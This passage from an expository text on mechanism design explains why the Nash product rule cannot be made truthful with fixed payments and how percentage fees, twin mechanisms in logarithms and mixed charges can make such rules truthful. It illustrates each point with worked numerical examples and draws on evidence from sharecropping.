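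Multiplying everyone's values by the same number leaves the allocation in a Triage auction unchanged. This property is weaker than scale invariance because everyone's values have to be rescaled together. For two items and two bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan show that Triage auctions are the only truthful auctions with this property that always achieve more than half of the maximum sum by some fixed margin. With more items, any such auction must still behave like an affine maximiser for a certain class of valuations. So although Roberts' theorem does not carry over to auctions as it stands, the known exceptions that come close to the maximum sum are still very similar to affine maximisers.

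Koutsoupias (2024), in *Mechanism design*, lists extending Roberts' theorem to combinatorial auctions and scheduling as a major open problem. In scheduling, the agents own machines and report how long each task would take on them. A truthful rule can handle each task separately. For example, it can give a task to the first machine whenever that machine's time is less than the square of the second machine's time. A complete list of the deterministic truthful rules exists for two machines and two tasks, but not for larger problems.

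### Other extensions

Many decisions, such as how to divide a budget, have infinitely many possible outcomes. If valuations were unrestricted, there might be no best outcome. Carbajal and colleagues therefore assume that valuations are continuous and prove a version of Roberts' theorem for this case. Similar versions hold for piecewise linear and for smooth valuations. However, none of these versions automatically covers the shared budgets discussed earlier, where each voter's valuation was the share that went to projects she approved.

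Another extension covers several decisions at once, when each agent's total value is the sum of her values for the decisions. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017) show that a truthful rule that respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of values in each decision, but the weights can differ between decisions. For example, a town could give parents more weight in choosing a school building and cyclists more weight in choosing a road layout.

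All of these results assume that losing a given sum of money is equally bad for an agent whatever the outcome. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, found that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the extra amount an agent would pay for $a$ instead of $b$ does not depend on how much she already has to pay for $b$. This weaker assumption fails for somebody who would pay 10 more for a better flat if the ordinary one were free, but only 5 more if the ordinary one already took most of her income.

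Ma and colleagues consider deterministic mechanisms that can reach every outcome, never pay the agents, and never leave an honest agent worse off than if she got her least preferred outcome for free. If there are three or more outcomes, and agents may have any of the standard preferences over money or even one preference of this other kind, the only truthful mechanisms let a single agent choose from a fixed price list. Charging percentage fees instead gives a more useful result, a counterpart to Roberts' theorem in which the logarithms of the valuations replace the valuations.

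## Why is the product not an affine maximiser, and can payments rescue it?

Fixed payments can make any affine maximiser truthful, as long as it breaks ties suitably. The product is not an affine maximiser, because its choice can change when an agent adds the same constant to all her values, while an affine maximiser's choice cannot. The product's choice does stay the same when she multiplies all her values by the same positive factor, which can change an affine maximiser's choice.

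### Constants and factors

Suppose there are two outcomes, $a$ and $b$, which agent 2 values at 1 and 3 respectively. The table compares the sum and the product for three possible reports by agent 1.

| Agent 1's values for $a$ and $b$ | Sums | Largest sum | Products | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 and 4 | $a$ | 4 and 3 | $a$ |
| (14, 11) | 15 and 14 | $a$ | 14 and 33 | $b$ |
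| (0.4, 0.1) | 1.4 and 3.1 | $b$ | 0.4 and 0.3 | $a$ |

The second row adds 10 to both of agent 1's original values. Both sums rise by 10, so $a$ still has the larger sum. But the product for $a$ rises by $10 \cdot 1$ and the product for $b$ by $10 \cdot 3$, so $b$ now has the larger product. The third row divides agent 1's original values by ten. This divides both products by ten, while the sums now depend mostly on agent 2.

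More generally, if agent $i$ adds $k$ to all her values, every total $\sum_j w_j v_j(a) + c_a$ rises by $w_i k$, and if she multiplies all her values by $\lambda > 0$, every product is scaled by $\lambda$.

Fixed payments lead to the first property. An agent with values $(4, 1)$ for $a$ and $b$ would pay up to 3 more for $a$, and so would an agent with values $(14, 11)$. At the same prices, they would want the same outcome. Carbajal and colleagues split a valuation into the differences between its values and "a shift parameter that does not affect incentives". A truthful mechanism with fixed payments cannot respond to that parameter, except when the agent is indifferent between two outcomes at the prices she faces.

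When there are at least three outcomes, a truthful rule that treats them all alike can have both properties only trivially, by always picking the same agent's favourite. By the theorem of Mishra and Sen, such a rule maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values. If two agents had positive weights and disagreed, either could change the choice by multiplying her values by a large enough number. Scale invariance rules this out, so only one agent can have a positive weight.

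### No price works

Adding a constant is not enough to prove that payments fail. If agent 1's only possible valuations were $(4, 1)$ and $(14, 11)$, we could charge her exactly 3 more for $a$ than for $b$. She would then be indifferent between the two outcomes under either valuation, so she would have no reason to lie.

Now replace $(14, 11)$ with $(14.5, 11)$. The product still picks $b$, since $33 > 14.5$, but agent 1's preference for $a$ is stronger than it was at $(4, 1)$. It has grown from 3 to 3.5, which violates weak monotonicity. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be her payments under the two outcomes. Honesty is optimal for both valuations only if

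$$4 - p_a \ge 1 - p_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 11 - p_b \ge 14.5 - p_a.$$

The first inequality requires $a$ to cost at most 3 more than $b$, and the second requires it to cost at least 3.5 more, so no payments satisfy both. If $a$ costs 3.2 more, for example, agent 1 gains by lying in both cases. With values $(4, 1)$ she prefers $b$, so she reports $(14.5, 11)$, and with values $(14.5, 11)$ she prefers $a$, so she reports $(4, 1)$.

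The product switches to $b$ because it depends on proportional changes in value. Moving from $a$ to $b$ triples agent 2's value. An agent with values $(4, 1)$ loses three quarters of her value in this move, but an agent with values $(14.5, 11)$ loses only about a quarter.

Carbajal and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, payments can make a rule truthful exactly when each agent faces a cutoff on the *difference* between her two values. The rule must choose $a$ when the difference $v_i(a) - v_i(b)$ is above the cutoff and $b$ when it is below. The cutoff can depend on the others' reports in any way. Under the product, each agent faces a cutoff on the *ratio* of her values instead. If all values are positive, the rule chooses $a$ when

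$$\frac{v_i(a)}{v_i(b)} > \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{v_j(b)}{v_j(a)}.$$

In the example, the product switches between outcomes when agent 1's value for $a$ is 3 times her value for $b$. On a graph with her value for $b$ on the horizontal axis and her value for $a$ on the vertical axis, this is a line of slope 3 through the origin, but a truthful rule has to switch along a line of slope 1. If agent 1 can have any positive values, the two lines coincide only when the product of the others' values is the same under both outcomes, so the others are collectively indifferent. If her value for $b$ were public and only her value for $a$ were private, the difference and the ratio would rise together and the conflict would disappear, but such cases are narrow.

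Payments cannot keep the gain from lying small either. Suppose agent 1's second possible valuation is $(299, 100)$. The product picks $b$, because $300 > 299$, so $a$ would have to cost at least 199 more than $b$. The valuation $(4, 1)$ still requires $a$ to cost at most 3 more. Under any payments, an agent with at least one of these valuations can therefore gain at least 98 by lying, and larger numbers make this gain as large as we like. The argument puts no limits on the payments, so it still holds if they are negative or so high that honest agents end up with a loss.

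### What Roberts' theorem adds

This argument uses two outcomes, two possible valuations for agent 1 and one for agent 2, so it applies to every larger problem that contains them. It doesn't need Roberts' theorem, which requires at least three outcomes. But it rules out only the exact product. Roberts' theorem, where it applies, also rules out the weighted product, the rules that maximise $\sum_i \ln(v_i + c)$, and every other rule that is not an affine maximiser.

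The theorem still applies with the non-negative values that the product needs because, as Ma and colleagues point out, its proof only requires the differences between an agent's values to be unrestricted.

Mishra and Sen's theorem still excludes the product and the weighted product when each agent's values are limited to an open interval and there are three or more outcomes, because both rules treat all outcomes alike. Mishra and Sen also show that a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike and all agents alike must maximise the plain sum if values can be anything from zero up, with or without an upper limit.

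None of this covers dividing goods, where agents cannot freely assign values to outcomes, as is also true in auctions. We therefore need a direct argument again.

The earlier example with two divisible goods provides one. Agent 2 values the goods at $(6, 4)$, as before. If agent 1 values them at $(v, w)$, with $w$ between two thirds of $v$ and the whole of it, the largest product gives her all of the second good and a share

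$$x = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{w}{v}\Big)$$

of the first. With values $(10, 7)$ she gets 15% of the first good, and with values $(50, 40)$ she gets 10%. The extra 5% is worth 0.5 to her in the first case and 2.5 in the second. For truthfulness it would have to cost at most 0.5, so that she is willing to take it when her values are $(10, 7)$, and at least 2.5, so that she is willing to leave it when they are $(50, 40)$. The product gives more of the first good to the agent who would pay less for it.

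### Could payments secure a rough approximation?

Perhaps we could settle for a truthful rule that always gets reasonably close to the largest product. Dobzinski and colleagues rule this out with an example in which Alice and Bob divide two indivisible goods, and both have additive valuations. Let $x$ be a large number and $t$ a much larger one. Alice values good A at 1 and good B at $x$. Bob's valuation is either $(x, x^3)$ or $(t, t + x^3)$. With $x = 100$ and $t = 10^9$, the values are:

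| | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 100 |
| Bob, first valuation | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Bob, second valuation | 1,000,000,000 | 1,001,000,000 |

Under Bob's first valuation, giving A to Alice and B to Bob has a product of $1 \cdot 10^6 = 10^6$. The opposite assignment has a product of $100 \cdot 100 = 10^4$, and every other allocation leaves somebody with nothing. A rule that always achieves more than 1/100 of the largest product must therefore give B to Bob.

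Under Bob's second valuation, good A alone is worth nearly as much to him as good B, so the opposite assignment, in which Alice gets B, is much better. Its product is $100 \cdot 10^9 = 10^{11}$, compared with $1.001 \cdot 10^9$ if Alice gets A.

But a truthful rule that gives Bob B under his first valuation cannot switch him to A under his second. His value for B minus his value for A has risen from 999,900 to 1,000,000. He takes B in the first case only if it costs at most 999,900 more than A, and he would take A in the second only if B cost at least 1,000,000 more. He cannot get nothing either, since his value for B has risen by about a billion. He must therefore get B again, either alone, which makes the product about a hundredth of its maximum, or with A, which leaves Alice with nothing and makes the product zero.

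Any truthful rule therefore misses the largest product by a factor of about 100 for at least one of Bob's valuations. In terms of the geometric mean, the factor is about 10. For general $x$ and $t$, the loss in the product is a factor of $x$ in the first case and

$$\frac{xt}{t + x^3}$$

in the second, which is close to $x$ if $t$ is far above $x^3$. We can make $x$ as large as we like, so no truthful rule with fixed payments can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum. More agents don't change this. We can add people who each want one good that nobody else values, and choose a larger $x$ to make up for the higher root in the geometric mean.

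The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gives Bob everything, because he values both goods more than Alice does under either valuation, so the product is zero. We could use the constants of an affine maximiser to exclude allocations that leave somebody with nothing. The rule would then give B to Bob under both valuations if the weights were equal, and to Alice under both if her weight were 20,000 times his. If her weight were in a tiny range around 10,100 times his, the choice would depend on Bob's report, but the rule would give B to Alice under his first valuation and to Bob under his second, which is wrong in both cases.

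The argument concerns rules that don't use chance. A coin toss between the two assignments that give each person one good is truthful without payments, since it does not depend on the reports. Its expected product is at least half the maximum in both cases. But random assignment does not work well for larger groups. Dobzinski and colleagues consider $n$ agents and $n$ goods, where each agent wants only one good and no two want the same one. If each good goes to a random agent, the chance that every agent gets the good they want is $1/n^n$, which is below one in 3,000 for five agents.

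### Weights that depend on the reports

The product is still closely related to weighted sums. For divisible goods, proportional fairness means that the ratios $v_i/v_i^*$ add up to at most $n$ for every alternative, where $v_i^*$ is agent $i$'s value at the allocation with the largest product. That allocation reaches $n$ exactly, so it also maximises the weighted sum with weights $w_i = 1/v_i^*$. If the product has exponents $b_i$, the weights become $b_i/v_i^*$. With two agents, the available values form a convex region in the plane, and the product is largest where the region touches the highest curve $v_1v_2 = \text{constant}$ that it can reach. The tangent to the curve at that point separates the curve from the region, and the weighted sum is constant along this tangent.

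In the two-good example, the product is largest at $(6.67, 5)$, so the weights are $1/6.67 = 0.15$ and $1/5 = 0.2$. The weighted values of the goods are the proportional gains from before. The first good is worth 1.2 to each agent, and the second is worth 0.3 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. The largest weighted sum is therefore 2. The division with values $(8, 4)$ also reaches 2, so even with the right weights, maximising the weighted sum doesn't determine how to divide the first good.

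An affine maximiser needs weights that are fixed before anybody reports, but the weights here depend on the reports. Suppose that agent 2 reports $(7.5, 2.5)$ instead of $(6, 4)$. As we saw earlier, maximising the product then gives agent 1 two thirds of the first good. The agents' reported values for their shares are $(5.33, 5)$, so the weights are now about 0.19 and 0.2. With the old weights of 0.15 and 0.2, the weighted value of the first good would be 1.2 for agent 1 and 1.5 for agent 2, and that of the second good would be 0.3 and 0.5, so agent 2 would receive both goods.

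### When no weights work

The relation to weighted sums can fail completely if the set of available values is not convex. Suppose two people are choosing one of three flats to share. The first is halfway between their workplaces, and each of the other two is next to one person's workplace and far from the other person's.

| Flat | Values | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | (3, 3) | 9 | $3w_1 + 3w_2$ |
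| Near the first workplace | (10, 0.5) | 5 | $10w_1 + 0.5w_2$ |
| Near the second workplace | (0.5, 10) | 5 | $0.5w_1 + 10w_2$ |

The halfway flat has the largest product, but no weights give it the largest weighted sum. The other two flats' weighted sums average $5.25(w_1 + w_2)$, while the halfway flat's is $3(w_1 + w_2)$, so at least one of the other two beats it for any non-negative weights that are not both zero. The weights $1/v_i^*$, which worked for divisible goods, give the halfway flat a total of 2 and each of the others 3.5. The flat with the largest product is therefore not proportionally fair here, because moving to either of the others gives one person a proportional gain larger than the other person's proportional loss.

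Allowing lotteries would make the set convex, but it would also change the best choice. A coin toss between the two flats near the workplaces gives each person an expected value of 5.25. The product of these expected values is about 27.6, so the toss beats the halfway flat.

We could also add a constant to the halfway flat's total. With equal weights of 1, a constant of 5 raises the total from 6 to 11, just above the 10.5 of the others. However, if both people double all their values, the totals become $12 + 5 = 17$ for the halfway flat and 21 for the others, so the choice changes. Doubling multiplies every product by four, so the ranking by product stays the same. The constant is also tied to one particular flat, so if the $(3, 3)$ compromise turned out to be one of the other flats, the constant would favour the wrong one.

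### Paying in the wrong units

When the set of values is convex, it is tempting to use the weights $1/v_i^*$ anyway and charge the usual payments for a weighted sum. In the two-good example, agent 1 would get a value of 10 if agent 2 were absent, and gets 6.67 when both report honestly. Agent 2 has therefore cost her 3.33. Agent 2's payment is this loss multiplied by the ratio of agent 1's weight to her own:

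$$\frac{0.15}{0.2} \cdot 3.33 = 2.5.$$

Her bundle is worth 5 to her, so she is left with 2.5.

If agent 2 reports $(0.6, 0.4)$ instead of $(6, 4)$, maximising the product still gives the same division, because she has divided both values by ten. Her reported value for her bundle falls to 0.5, so her weight rises from 0.2 to 2 and her payment falls to 0.25. She can bring the payment as close to zero as she likes by reporting even smaller numbers. If she also changes the ratio between her values and reports $(0.0075, 0.0025)$, she gets the bundle that she values at 6 for a payment of about 0.004. The proof that affine maximisers can be truthful does not apply here because it requires weights that she cannot influence.

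Cole and colleagues point out that for an objective like the product, which does not depend on the units of each agent's valuation, a mechanism that uses only money would have to elicit those units before setting payments. A charge of 3 strongly deters an agent whose values are around 5 and barely deters one whose values are around 5,000, yet the product treats the two alike if their values are in the same proportions. A suitable charge would have to scale with the agent's own values, as a percentage of her value does.

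## Can charging a share of the value make the product truthful?

In 2023, Dobzinski and colleagues proposed charging agents a percentage of their value, much as a lawyer takes a third of a client's compensation or a landlord takes a share of a shop's sales as rent. They proved that suitable percentage fees make the product-maximising rule truthful, and published the journal version of their paper in July 2026.

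In their model, agent $i$ pays a share $p_i$ of her value for the chosen outcome $a$ and keeps $(1-p_i)\,v_i(a)$. The share may depend on what everybody reported, but it applies to her true value. She still wants the largest possible value minus payment, so only the form of the payment has changed. If the truth would bring her $a$ at a fee of $p$, and a lie would bring her $b$ at a fee of $q$, truthfulness requires

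$$(1-p)\,v_i(a) \;\ge\; (1-q)\,v_i(b).$$

Fees must be at least zero and less than 100%. Charging every agent 100% would leave them with nothing regardless of what they reported, so every rule would count as truthful.

### The fee

Let $a^*$ be the outcome with the largest product of reported valuations. Agent $i$'s fee is

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)}{\max_b \prod_{j \ne i} v_j(b)}.$$

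The fraction is the share she keeps. It divides the other agents' product at the chosen outcome by the largest product they could have had if the rule had ignored her. She therefore gives up a share equal to the proportion by which she lowers their product, whereas in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism an agent pays the amount by which she lowers the others' sum.

To prove truthfulness, multiply her true value by the share she keeps:

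$$(1-p_i)\,v_i(a^*) = \frac{v_i(a^*)\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)}{\max_b \prod_{j \ne i} v_j(b)}.$$

She cannot influence the denominator. The numerator is her true valuation multiplied by the others' reported valuations, and if she is honest, the rule chooses the outcome that maximises it.

In the earlier example, agent 1 values $a$ and $b$ at $(4, 1)$ and agent 2 values them at $(1, 3)$. The table gives the fee each agent would pay under each outcome.

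| Outcome | Values | Product | Agent 1's fee | Agent 1 keeps | Agent 2's fee | Agent 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (4, 1) | 4 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | (1, 3) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The rule chooses $a$. Agent 1 pays two thirds of her value for $a$, because $a is worth a third as much to agent 2 as $b$ is. Agent 2 pays nothing, because $a$ is also agent 1's favourite. If agent 1 lied to get $b$, she would keep 1 instead of 1.33, and if agent 2 lied to get $b$, she would keep 0.75 instead of 1.

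Whatever agent 1 reports, she faces the same choice between a third of her value for $a$ and all of her value for $b$. She prefers $a$ exactly when she values it more than three times as much as $b$, which is where the product switches between them. Fixed payments could not make truthful reporting optimal at both $(4, 1)$ and $(14.5, 11)$. With percentage fees, an agent with values $(14.5, 11)$ keeps 4.83 under $a$ and 11 under $b$, so she is willing to report truthfully and get $b$.

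The fees also solve the problem of Alice and Bob, for whom no truthful rule with fixed payments came close to the largest product. Alice values good A at 1 and good B at 100, so she would get a value of 101 from both if Bob were absent. Bob therefore keeps 100/101 of his value if he takes A, and 1/101 if he takes B. If he values A at 100 and B at 1,000,000, he would keep about 99 from A and 9,900 from B. If he values them at 1,000,000,000 and 1,001,000,000, he would keep about 990 million from A and 9.9 million from B. In both cases he prefers the good he would receive under the allocation with the largest product, but in the first case he pays 99% of his value as a fee.

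In the example with two divisible goods, agent 2 could raise the value of her bundle from 5 to 6 by reporting $(7.5, 2.5)$ instead of $(6, 4)$. If she is honest, agent 1 gets 6.67 out of a possible 10, so agent 2 keeps two thirds of 5, or 3.33. If she lies, agent 1 gets only 5.33, so agent 2 keeps 53% of 6, or 3.2. Dividing all her reported values by ten no longer helps, because her fee depends only on agent 1's report and the chosen division.

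### The same mechanism in logarithms

The proof resembles the one for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism because the two mechanisms are the same after a change of scale. An agent who wants to keep as much as possible also wants the logarithm of what she keeps to be as large as possible, and

$$\ln\big((1-p)\,v_i(a)\big) = \ln v_i(a) - \ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The right side is the valuation $\ln v_i$ minus a fixed payment of $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$. The payment is zero when the fee is zero, 0.69 when the fee is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%. As the fee approaches 100%, the payment grows without limit.

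We can therefore convert any mechanism with percentage fees and positive valuations into one with fixed payments. We replace each valuation with its logarithm and each fee $p$ with the payment $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$, and keep the same outcomes. A lie that helps a participant in one mechanism also helps them in the other, so if either mechanism is truthful, both are. Dobzinski and colleagues call the two "twin mechanisms". They credit Cole and colleagues with first noticing the connection between the product and the logarithms, in a mechanism that takes away goods instead of money.

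The twin of the rule that maximises the product is the rule that maximises $\sum_i \ln v_i(a)$. Because this is a sum, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make the twin rule truthful. In the example, agent 1's logarithms are $(\ln 4, 0)$ and agent 2's are $(0, \ln 3)$, so the sum is larger for $a$. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have $\ln 3$ instead of 0, so agent 1 pays $\ln 3$. Solving $\ln\frac{1}{1-p} = \ln 3$ gives $p = \frac{2}{3}$, the same fee as before.

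Other facts about fixed payments convert in the same way. Weak monotonicity concerns the difference between an agent's values for two outcomes. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so with percentage fees the condition concerns the ratio of the two values instead. If a change in one agent's report moves the choice from $a$ to $b$, the ratio of her value for $b$ to her value for $a$ cannot have fallen.

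Approximation guarantees do not convert as well. If two agents each value an outcome at 1,000,000, the natural logarithms of their values add up to 27.6. An outcome that each values at about 250,000 still reaches 90% of this sum, but its geometric mean is only a quarter as large. Dobzinski and colleagues therefore had to design fast approximate mechanisms for percentage fees separately.

### A counterpart to Roberts' theorem

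Roberts' theorem applies when agents can assign any real numbers to the outcomes. If an agent can assign any positive numbers, her logarithms can be any real numbers, so the theorem applies to the twin mechanism without further work. Suppose that a deterministic rule is truthful with percentage fees, and that it chooses each of at least three outcomes for some reports. Its twin is then an affine maximiser of the logarithms, which maximises

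$$\sum_i \beta_i \ln v_i(a) + c_a$$

for some non-negative weights $\beta_i$, not all zero, and some constants $c_a$. Taking exponentials and writing $\alpha_a$ for $e^{c_a}$, we find that the original rule maximises

$$\alpha_a \prod_i v_i(a)^{\beta_i}.$$

So the only rules that percentage fees can make truthful in this setting are weighted versions of the Nash product, with a fixed multiplier for each outcome.

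The exponents affect the fees. If agent 1 has an exponent of 2 in the example, the rule compares $4^2 \cdot 1 = 16$ with $1^2 \cdot 3 = 3$, and she keeps $\sqrt{1/3}$ of her value, or about 58%, instead of a third. The multipliers can express a bias for or against an outcome. If $\alpha_a$ is $\frac{1}{2}$ for one outcome and 1 for the rest, that outcome wins only if its product is more than twice that of any other. In the earlier example of three flats, a constant added to the halfway flat's sum was no longer large enough when both people doubled their values. A multiplier on the product still works in that case, because doubling the values changes every product by the same factor.

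The theorem rules out the sum as well as the minimum. Suppose agent 2 values $a$ and $b$ at $(1, 3)$, as before. The rule that maximises the sum chooses $a$ if agent 1's values are $(4, 1)$ and $b$ if they are $(0.9, 0.1)$. Agent 1 does best by reporting $(4, 1)$ honestly only if the share of her value she keeps under $b$ is at most 4 times the share she keeps under $a$. At $(0.9, 0.1)$, it must be at least 9 times as large. No percentage fees satisfy both conditions, just as no fixed payments could make the product rule truthful.

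Like the original, the theorem does not cover choices between two outcomes or the division of goods, so percentage fees might make other rules truthful in auctions. But if losing has a known positive value and each agent's only private information is her value for winning, the two kinds of fee can make exactly the same rules truthful.

### When values can be zero

A percentage fee below 100% cannot deter an agent from misreporting if her honest report would leave her with nothing, because any outcome she values at more than zero is still better for her. For example, when two people want the same indivisible good, every allocation has a product of zero. If we broke this tie by giving the good to the person with the higher report, each would exaggerate as much as possible.

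In such cases, Dobzinski and colleagues choose the null outcome, which is worth zero to everyone. This removes the incentive to lie. Suppose an agent's honest report leads to the null outcome but some lie leads to another outcome $w$. The product of the reported valuations at $w$ is positive, so all the other agents value $w$ at more than zero. But with her true valuation the product at $w$ is zero, so she must value $w$ at zero herself and gains nothing from the lie.

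To avoid wasting goods, we could instead allow a fee of 100% in these cases only. Somebody could then receive the good but would have to hand over its whole value.

### Combining shares with fixed payments

Deb and Mishra (2014), in *Implementation with Contingent Contracts*, study a more flexible charge. An agent keeps a share $r$ of her value, greater than zero and at most 1, and also pays a fixed sum $t$, which can be negative, so she ends up with $r\,v_i(a) - t$. If each agent has only finitely many possible valuations, such charges can make a rule truthful whenever it breaks ties consistently and maximises a function of the agents' values that never falls when somebody's value rises. The sum and the minimum qualify as well as the product, so the product is no longer special.

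What an agent keeps rises with her true value for the outcome. Valuation $v$ covers valuation $v'$ if an agent with $v$ would value the outcome that the rule chooses for $v'$ at least as much as an agent with $v'$ does. The agent with $v$ could then report $v'$ and end up at least as well off as an agent with $v'$, so a truthful mechanism must leave her at least that well off when she reports $v$. This is impossible if valuations cover one another in a cycle and at least one of the comparisons is strict. Deb and Mishra prove that when there are finitely many valuations, the rule can be made truthful if no such cycle exists.

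A rule that maximises an increasing function $W$ has no such circles. If $v$ covers $v'$, the outcome chosen for $v'$ scores at least as high under $v$ as under $v'$, so the maximum of $W$ is at least as large under $v$ as under $v'$. Around a circle, all these maxima must therefore be equal, and consistent tie-breaking rules out this remaining case.

In one of their examples, agent 2 values two outcomes at $(4, 2)$ and agent 1 values them at either $(3, 5)$ or $(1, 2)$. The rule that maximises the minimum chooses the first outcome in the first case and the second outcome in the second. This violates weak monotonicity, so fixed payments cannot make the rule truthful. But suppose agent 1 keeps all of her value if she reports $(3, 5)$ and half of it if she reports $(1, 2)$. With true values $(3, 5)$ she keeps 3 by being honest and 2.5 by lying, and with true values $(1, 2)$ she keeps 1 either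 way, so she never gains by lying. This doesn't contradict the counterpart to Roberts' theorem, since agent 1 has only two possible valuations.

The combination can also balance the budget, which the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments often cannot. A mechanism that maximises the sum can let each of $n$ agents keep $1/n$ of her value and receive $1/n$ of the others' reported values, so that everyone ends up with an equal share of the total. The three neighbours who chose the library, with values of 4, 6 and 3, would each end up with $13/3$, and the payments between them would add up to zero.

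Dobzinski and colleagues point out that neither their results nor Deb and Mishra's follow from the other's, because the papers allow different payments and make different assumptions. One advantage of their fee is that it comes from a simple formula and works for infinitely many possible valuations, whereas Deb and Mishra's general construction needs a complete list of the valuations an agent might have. It is still unknown which rules become truthful if the designer can attach either a fixed payment or a percentage fee to each outcome.

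### Who measures the value?

A percentage fee has to be a share of the agent's real value. If it were a share of her reported value, she could again cut her payment by dividing all her reported values by ten. Somebody must therefore find out what the outcome is really worth to her.

Dobzinski and colleagues reply that this is necessary only for the outcome the rule chooses. A government that sells a licence in return for a share of the revenue can check tax returns, and doesn't need to know what a different licence would have earned. A company that divides resources between its departments can often see what each department does with them. In sharecropping, where a tenant farmer pays the landowner part of the harvest, the landowner can take the right share of the crop without knowing what it is worth, as long as the tenant's value for the crop is proportional to its size.

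Even in business, measuring the value can be expensive. *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification* (Ball and Pekkarinen, 2024) describes a 2017 deal in which Cardiva Medical bought assets from a developer of medical devices. Cardiva paid $100,000 at closing and agreed to a 5% royalty on net sales, up to a cap of $7.5 million. It had to submit quarterly sales reports, which the seller could have an accountant check.

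Ball and Pekkarinen show why a cap makes sense when only the buyer sees her income and audits cost money. In the auction that earns the seller the most after audit costs, the winner pays a royalty proportional to her income up to a cap, and the seller audits her only if she claims to owe less than the cap. Above the cap, the royalty no longer depends on her income, so there is nothing to check. The fee for the product can't save on audits in the same way, because it has no cap. The proof requires the buyer to keep the same share of her value however large it is.

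Even if we can observe values, punishing agents whose reports prove false doesn't prevent all lies, because an agent can lie about the outcomes that the rule doesn't choose. In the first example, agent 2 could report $(0.1, 3)$ instead of $(1, 3)$. The products would then be 0.4 and 3, the rule would choose $b$, and her value for $b$ would be exactly what she had reported, so an audit would find nothing wrong. The percentage fee still deters the lie, because she would keep only 0.75. Deb and Mishra add that real incomes are usually uncertain, so a surprising income doesn't prove that anybody lied. A percentage fee still works in this case if agents care only about averages, since keeping a third of an uncertain income means keeping a third of its average.

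The assumption that values are observable is nevertheless very strong. Ball and Pekkarinen note that if income were public and payments could depend on it in any way, the seller could take everything. The winner would pay her bid and later hand over the difference between her income and the bid, so she would end up with nothing regardless of her bid. The assumption mostly fails for inheritances, because no tax return shows how much an heir enjoys a piano.

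### Fees and effort

Charging a share of the value also discourages work, and many outcomes are valuable only if somebody works. Alfred Marshall argued in 1890 that a farmer who gives half of the harvest to the landlord will not do any work or make any investment that returns less than twice its cost. By the same reasoning, the return must be at least three times the cost under a fee of two thirds, and a hundred times the cost under Bob's fee of 99%.

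Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, tested Marshall's claim with 304 tenant farmers in Uganda whose contracts let them keep 50% of their harvest. The researchers then let tenants in some randomly chosen villages keep 75%. These tenants produced 60% more on average and used more than twice as much fertiliser. Another group kept 50% but received extra money that did not depend on the harvest, and they did not produce significantly more. The higher output therefore seems to come from the incentive, not from having more money. Measurement is a problem here too, because tenants who owe a share have a reason to under-report their harvest, so the researchers measured the crops before they were harvested.

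Stiglitz (1974), in *Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping*, also found that shares need not lead to too little work if the landowner can easily observe effort, because the contract can then specify it. If effort is hard to observe, a share of the crop gives a worker more reason to work than a fixed wage does. Under a fixed rent, the worker would keep everything she adds, but she would also bear the whole loss in a drought. Like a crop share, a percentage fee carries less risk for the person paying it than a fixed payment does, because it falls when things go badly.

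Dobzinski and colleagues take the valuations as given. If they depended on effort, the mechanism with the fee might not be truthful. Suppose outcomes $a$ and $b$ give agent 1 different plots of land, worth 4 and 1 to her after subtracting the cost of her work. Let the harvest be proportional to her effort, and the cost of effort to its square. If she keeps a share $s$ of the harvest, she works $s$ times as hard and ends up with $s^2$ times the plot's full value. The fee of two thirds leaves her with $4/9$ from plot $a$, while plot $b$ has no fee and leaves her with 1, so she would lie to get $b$.

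In this special case, we could repair the mechanism by letting her keep $\sqrt{1/3}$ of the harvest, so that squaring the share gives a third again. But that requires knowing how her effort responds to the fee, and she would still work less than without a fee. *Bidding and Drilling under Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ordin and Roberts, 2022), a study of oil leases in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, found that this effect on effort changes how auction designs rank by revenue.

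### What the agents keep

The rule maximises the product of the agents' values before they pay, which can be very different from the product of what they keep. In the example with two divisible goods, agent 1 values its bundle at 6.67 and pays half of that as a fee, while agent 2 values its bundle at 5 and pays a third, so both keep 3.33. Giving each agent half of each good and charging nothing would have left both with 5. It would also have been truthful, since an equal split does not depend on the reports.

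The guarantee that each of $n$ agents gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods has the same limitation. In this example, that share is 5 for each agent, but both are left with less than 5 after the fees.

Dobzinski and colleagues accept that maximising the product of what agents keep after fees might sometimes be fairer, but they use values before fees for two reasons. First, researchers who work on truthful mechanisms usually study which choice rules payments can support, and a choice rule concerns outcomes, not money. Second, people often judge whether a division of goods is fair without considering how much money anyone has.

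The second reason is more convincing in some cases than others. In a land reform, the government might spend the fees on schools or roads, and citizens could reasonably judge the division of land separately from the taxes on it. But two siblings dividing an estate would have to give 5 of their 11.67 units of value to an outsider, and they would probably prefer the equal split.

*Fair division with money* can also mean that the payments count towards fairness. *Two Birds With One Stone* (2021) takes the bundles from an allocation with the largest product of valuations and reassigns them to maximise the sum of valuations. It then adds payments so that no agent prefers another's bundle and payment to her own. This achieves at least a fixed fraction of the largest Nash social welfare for very general valuations, though the payments may have to be large.

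## What can be done without money?

Siblings who don't want to hand part of an estate to an outsider could try to manage without payments. Others have no choice because they have no money of their own, as is usually the case for teams that share a company's computers. But without payments, people can often gain by lying about their valuations when a rule maximises the product.

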